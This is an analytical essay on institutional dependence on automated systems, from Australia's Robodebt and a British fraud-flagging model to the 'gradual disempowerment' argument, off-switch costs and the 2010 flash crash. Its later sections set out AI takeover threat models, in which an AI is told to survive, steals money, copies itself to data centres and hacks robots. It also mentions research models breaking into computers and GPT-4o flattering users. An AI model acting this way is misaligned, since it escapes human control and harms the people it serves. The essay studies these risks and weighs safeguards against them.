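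In principle, people could override the software at several points. Recipients could send in payslips, but the department was asking about jobs from up to five years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department had also left the responsible division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. For those who had moved house and never saw the letter, the software's default became the decision without any review.

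Staff could have caught many errors by phoning employers, as they used to. But the government had planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. It expected to save A$1.7 billion through a package whose main part was Robodebt. Those savings depended on staff leaving most cases alone, so managers could not restore the old checks without giving up the target.

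The tribunal's override helped only the people whose cases reached it, because the department treated each ruling as a one-off. A practical override of a system that handles thousands of cases a week requires someone who can stop the method itself, and the people with that power wanted the savings.

There is a good case that this was mainly a political failure. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff handled the cases, and it too relied on the tax data when people did not respond. But the software made the mistake easy to repeat. An employee who had to phone each person before raising a debt would have kept hearing that people had been out of work for half the year.

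The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these weak points. It recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions, that tribunals publish important welfare rulings, and that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. It also recommended that the department generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. This pause would help people who object, but not those who never got the letter. People who never got the letter are better protected by the requirement, which the government accepted in November 2019, to have further evidence before claiming a debt.

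### How easily the government could stop

By the removal test, the Australian state did not depend on Robodebt. It could keep paying benefits without averaging incomes and go back to asking for payslips and bank statements. The department had even been hiring large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly. The change took about two months once the Solicitor-General had given his opinion.

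Stopping the scheme would not have hurt the budget much either. The department reported in September 2019 that it had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recouped A$785 million. Even if all the money had been recouped lawfully, the gain would have been A$179 million, far below the forecast. Ministers and officials had other reasons to keep the scheme going, such as the savings they had promised and the embarrassment of admitting that it was unlawful. Many recipients depended on their next payment to live, and the department could deduct the supposed debt from it.

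### Machine learning in the British benefits system

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to help decide whom to investigate. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The model flags advance requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff decides whether to pay. The department was still using it in 2025, when members of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised concerns about its effect on vulnerable claimants.

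The department's own analysts found that the model wrongly picked out some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The campaign group Public Law Project obtained their assessment, and the Guardian reported it in December 2024. The department had withheld the details of which groups fared worst, and argued that the model raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a person always makes the final decision.

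That safeguard matters because even a fairly accurate model will flag mostly honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 requests are fraudulent, and the model flags 60% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Staff then receive 1,200 fraudulent requests and 4,900 honest ones, so about four in five people under suspicion have done nothing wrong.

This arrangement appears much safer than Robodebt because the model's output only prompts a review and creates no debt. But its mistakes are harder to challenge. Every averaged debt relied on the same readable step, so a court could discredit the whole method by examining one person's pay. A British claimant who proves that a request was honest has not shown that the model was wrong to flag it, because any useful model will sometimes flag honest people. Unfair treatment can be detected only by comparing thousands of claims, and the department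 holds the data. Publishing the rules, as the Royal Commission recommended, would therefore achieve less here than another of its proposals, an independent body with the power to audit automated decisions for bias.

Such a body could also test whether British staff can override the model in practice. It could give two groups of staff the same past requests, with known outcomes, and tell only one group which requests the model had flagged. If that group turned down more of the honest requests, staff would be deferring to the model. If both groups did equally well, the department's defence would be much stronger. Honest claimants would still have to wait for the check, though, and people who ask for an advance often have little to live on in the meantime.

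## The argument that dependence ends in loss of control

Once the Australian government decided to end Robodebt, it could do so quickly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such corrections will become harder as AI takes over the work for which institutions now need people. Nothing in their argument requires an AI to rebel. People lose control because companies, voters and governments keep making choices that seem sensible at the time. The argument has five premises:

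1. Markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people's work, spending and consent.
2. AI could come to do nearly all the work and thinking that these systems now get from people.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that replace people, and those that hold back lose ground.
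4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to make them do so.
5. When people lose influence over the economy, the culture or the state, they also find it harder to keep their influence over the other two.

If all five claims are true, people could permanently lose the ability to steer society and, in the worst case, to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any sudden advance in AI, and even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

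### What institutions need from people

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to people for their work, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, most people would have too little income to matter as customers, unless they owned shares or the state supported them.

People could get richer and still lose influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while consumer spending doubles from 70 to 140. Consumers can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy has dropped from 70% to 14%. Most producers now serve other customers, such as AI-run companies that buy chips and electricity from each other. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the new customers bid up the price of necessities. If housing, food and electricity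 cost three times as much, a doubled income buys a third less of them.

Employers may start replacing people before AI is clearly better at the job. They can copy an AI worker in minutes, while a person needs years of training and comes with payroll taxes, safety rules and a minimum wage. Students also avoid occupations they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so good pay in the early years would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

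Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated police force might have followed its orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the rentier state, a country that relies on income such as oil revenue, as their main precedent. Its government needs little tax from its citizens, so it can give them less say.

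Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but that limit would disappear if AI systems produced ideas and passed them on to each other.

A healthy institution that tries to keep the others in line can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the state for their living, while the state would no longer rely on their taxes.

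Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Rich democracies also pay pensions to people whose work they no longer need. But Norway still needs its nurses and taxpayers, and pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has ever been able to do without most of its people, so there is no historical evidence on whether democratic habits would survive in one that could.

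A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the first premise. If institutions already serve people badly, the feedback meant to correct them may be too weak to rely on. People would then have less influence to lose, but the loss would be harder to prevent.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related danger in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Kulveit and colleagues quote his prediction that machine learning will improve our ability to "get what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". One of his examples is the difference between preventing crime and reducing reported crime.

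Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall by about 60. If they make the reporting form so tedious that only 400 victims complete it, reports fall by 200. Shame, or fear that a newspaper would find out, might stop a police chief from doing that. Software that searched thousands of policies for the largest fall in reports would choose the tedious form unless somebody had thought to rule it out.

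People game their targets too. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) describe how China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, then looked for more reliable measures after officials learned to manipulate the figures. Christiano's argument also assumes that AI will get better at hitting targets faster than people get better at setting them. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows that this can happen, but the flattery was easy to notice. If a model improved a school's test results by narrowing what children learned, the narrowing might go unnoticed for years.

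Christiano also feared that training would produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, dominate a system and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. That part of his argument is closer to the traditional fear of an AI takeover.

### An off switch that costs too much to use

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible "self-reinforcing dependence" on AI, in which AI speeds up business until people cannot follow it, so companies need more AI just to keep pace. At first AI writes emails, but later it supervises departments and runs supply chains too large for any person to oversee. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over, although the evidence for such losses is so far stronger for students than for experienced doctors.

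A company can still stop the software by cutting the power to its servers. Whether it would want to depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the system is doing serious damage, the size *H* of that damage, and the cost *C* of doing without the system. Switching it off is worthwhile if:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose H is 100. If the system is easy to replace, C might be 1, and a 1% suspicion would justify switching it off. If hospitals, banks and power companies all run on it, C might be 60, and the people in charge would have to be more than 60% sure. With an opaque system, they might not become that sure until most of the damage had happened. Withdrawing Claude Fable 5 caused most of its users little disruption because the model was so new.

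Competition makes it even harder to give up automated systems. A government that switched off its automated defences would be exposed to rivals that had kept theirs. A company that returned to human managers might lose customers to faster competitors. Governments and companies might refuse to go first even if they would prefer that everyone switched off together.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. They call the final stage "irreversible entanglement", but the history of power grids suggests that "irreversible" is too strong. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, without shutting down the grid. Companies could similarly replace AI systems one at a time, provided they had substitutes and noticed the problem years before it became urgent.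 Keeping a fallback ready lowers C, so dependence becomes permanent only if people let their fallbacks decay.

### Resistance and the crash of 6 May 2010

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that people would fight back. He objects that the feedback in gradual scenarios only makes things worse, and that people look on while society slides towards catastrophe. New technology has often provoked revolt. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects strong differences between countries, because the United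 States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

Jedlička is right that conflict gets little space in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and give reasons why AI might defeat it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Protesters are harder to ignore when the police might side with them, and harder to suppress when the government doesn't know their plans. AI could remove all these advantages. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

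The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 tests whether people correct automated systems caught in feedback loops. That afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. Share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes.

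The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. Meanwhile, some companies' shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. This account comes from the official inquiry, but experts still dispute how much the one program contributed.

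On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved trading halts for individual shares. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in them would stop for five minutes. The SEC later replaced these halts with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. On 24 August 2015 the new system caused nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders found it harder to work out what the funds were worth. Regulators and exchanges then revised the rules again.

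This is the kind of correction Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios, and it shows that automation does not always continue unopposed. The correction took work, however. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people had to campaign for institutions such as the SEC, deposit insurance and libel law, and keep revising them.

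The halts also made automated trading safer without making the market less dependent on it. During the crash, the fall ended with an automatic pause, because people were too slow to understand what was happening. The conditions for a remedy were unusually good because the damage was visible within minutes, could be measured in dollars, and hurt investors whom regulators listen to. A trading halt also costs little and applies to every trader, so nobody loses business by complying, whereas a law that required companies to keep human managers would cost them money every year and give foreign competitors an advantage. People who received false welfare debts in Australia had far less influence than investors and waited years for a correction.

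### Slow adoption and institutional control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have plenty of time to adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defends their earlier essay, which compared AI to electricity. They argue that AI helps or harms people when people use it, which may be long after a laboratory develops it. First a company has to turn the model into a product, then users have to learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws have to change. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology.

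*AI as Normal Technology* allows for continued improvement in AI's abilities, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute it. Its argument depends on how people use AI, and the evidence on that is mixed. Slides it includes from a talk by Narayanan show that, at an early stage, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, though people are still involved in most changes. An AI developer probably adopts AI faster than almost any other employer, so people are likely to do a larger share of the work elsewhere.

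Slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment but not necessarily prevent it, and Kulveit and colleagues already assume that change is slow. The inertia that keeps old equipment in control towers would also make AI hard to remove once it was in place.

Institutions could also lose control in practice while formally keeping it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Whether they would lose control by doing so depends on whether they could stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still be able to change the arrangement. It becomes permanent disempowerment only when they have no realistic way to take the authority back.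 A company could test this by having its managers run one division without AI advice for three months. If the division did much worse than the others, the chief executive's right to overrule the AI would be of little practical use.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the AI, such as regulation and the slow pace of organisations, to limit what it can do. Such limits are plausible for a hospital, which cannot change its procedures without the consent of doctors and regulators, but less so for a new company with no human staff to retrain.

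### Markets and bureaucracies as older machines

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi argue that people have lived for two centuries with vast systems that nobody fully understands or controls. A market reduces everything about a product to a price, and a bureaucracy reduces a person to a set of categories. Both discard most of the detail because nobody could coordinate millions of people otherwise, but discarding it can hurt people.

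Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the 19th-century grain trade in Chicago. Buyers wanted to order wheat without inspecting it, so the trade sorted it into a few grades. The owners of grain elevators, the large buildings that stored the wheat, bought from farmers and mixed in just enough good wheat to lift poor wheat into a higher grade. Farmers felt the owners were robbing them but had difficulty explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI does to them.

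This history weakens the claim that opaque steering is new, but it also shows what protected people in the past. The elevators needed the farmers' wheat, and the farmers could vote. In 1871 Illinois put the grading of grain under state inspectors. If AI-run companies bought mainly from each other, people who felt cheated would have nothing to withhold from them. They might still have their votes, so their protection would depend heavily on whether the state still needed its citizens.

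Human officials offer a further protection. According to research cited by Farrell and Shalizi, an official who meets an unusual case can use it to refine their understanding of the rule, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with great confidence. Pricing software and social media feeds act without an official in between, but they still depend on tenants paying and users watching.

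However, the need for people has been a weak protection. Maoist China could not have survived without its peasants, yet it let millions of them die. Provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the need for people still set a limit, since the government eventually had to abandon the policy to feed the country. An AI-run economy might have no such limit.

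Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI can replace bureaucracy. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could settle how much each should count. That is a good reason for governments to leave such choices to people. But a government that wanted quick decisions might hand them to AI anyway, and the public would then lose its say and get bad decisions.

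Their joint article with Gopnik and Evans also describes large models as tools for reorganising what people have written, which depend on human authors and on people who rate the models' answers. If correct, this would undermine the second premise. The description fit many systems reasonably well in early 2025, but it fits less well now that models trained on problems whose answers a program can check have proved theorems that no person had proved. Models still do worse on work that a program can't check, so for now the second premise is more plausible for mathematics than for management.

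### Takeover without dependence

Some people who worry about AI think dependence is irrelevant to loss of control, because a sufficiently capable AI could take control whether or not society relied on it. In their view, it would be enough for one team to build, just once, a system that would do this.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two ways people could lose control of AI even if no hospital or bank depended on it. In one, somebody releases a capable AI without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. It steals money online, copies itself to data centres around the world, and hacks robots to act for it. In the other, AI takes over AI research. If a system worked 100 times as fast as a person, ten thousand copies could do the work of a million researchers, provided they divided it perfectly and had enough chips for their experiments. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress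 into a year, and people might lose control before they understood the new systems.

The break-ins by research models in 2026 weakly support this view, since nobody had put those models in charge of anything, though breaking into a computer falls far short of controlling a society. The break-ins also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

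An AI that seized power today would also need people. Its chips would wear out, and replacing them takes TSMC's engineers and ASML's machines. It would have to persuade those people, threaten them or build robots that could do their work.

A takeover therefore does not require dependence, but dependence would make one easier. As the economy came to need fewer people, a hostile AI would need fewer of them too. Companies would already have given it access to their bank accounts and factories, and switching it off would have become very expensive. Jedlička is confident in resistance but accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public thought.

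### Safety measures for the two routes

Sienicki and Sienicki treat sudden catastrophe and gradual disempowerment as separate chains of events, and warn that blocking one path leaves others open. Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, along with the usual precautions of AI developers, work mainly against one of the two routes:

| Measure | Effect on gradual loss of control | Effect on a takeover |
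|---|---|---|
| Training each model to follow its instructions | Small, and could speed up the replacement of people | Large, if the training works |
| Isolating models during tests and guarding their files against theft | None | Large |
| Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI project | None | Some, if the threat is credible |
| Keeping staff and older software ready to take over | Large | Small |
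| Taxing AI profits to pay for human work | Some, while governments still want to | None |
| Limiting what AI may own or decide alone | Some, while companies comply | Small, because a hostile AI would ignore the limits |
| Slowing AI development in every country | Some | Some |

Making AI models follow instructions reliably could worsen the gradual loss of human influence. Managers hesitate to leave decisions to an AI they do not trust, so a reliable model would replace people sooner. Even if each model did exactly what its owner wanted, competition could push the owners to leave everyone else with less and less influence.

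Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy centres on sabotage. They want states to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking. But gradual dependence consists of thousands of companies buying ordinary software, so there is no project to sabotage. Destroying a system that hospitals already relied on would cause the same harm that makes dependence dangerous.

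Measures against gradual disempowerment have a different weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them, and that countries with strict rules may fall behind those without them. They regard such rules mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn, in a passage of their original essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. Keeping a fallback ready limits the damage from ordinary breakdowns if they are right, and also makes it more practical to switch AI off if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

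### What a stall or unreliable AI would change

If AI's abilities stopped growing, companies would keep replacing people for a while. If they needed ten years to make full use of a new ability, for example, a stall today would leave up to ten more years of replacement. After that, people would keep the work that AI still did badly and some of their bargaining power, so the second premise would be false. A stall would also give legislators time to catch up, but it would not restore jobs or skills that people had already lost.

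Whether AI's unreliability protects workers' jobs depends on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year, while an AI system costs $10,000 but makes extra mistakes that cost $70,000. If the employer pays for those mistakes, the clerk is cheaper by $20,000. If customers bear $60,000 of the cost, the AI costs the employer only $20,000, and the clerk loses the job. Unreliable systems can therefore spread wherever those who choose them can make others pay for the failures, as the Australian government did when it calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income.

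People who depend on an unreliable system suffer from its errors while it runs and from its absence when it stops, so they are worse off than people who depend on a reliable one. But frequent, obvious failures also give regulators a reason to act, as the 2010 crash did, and give companies a reason to keep trained staff. A system that failed only once in 20 years would give them neither reason, and by the time it failed, many of the people who knew how to do the work without it would have retired.
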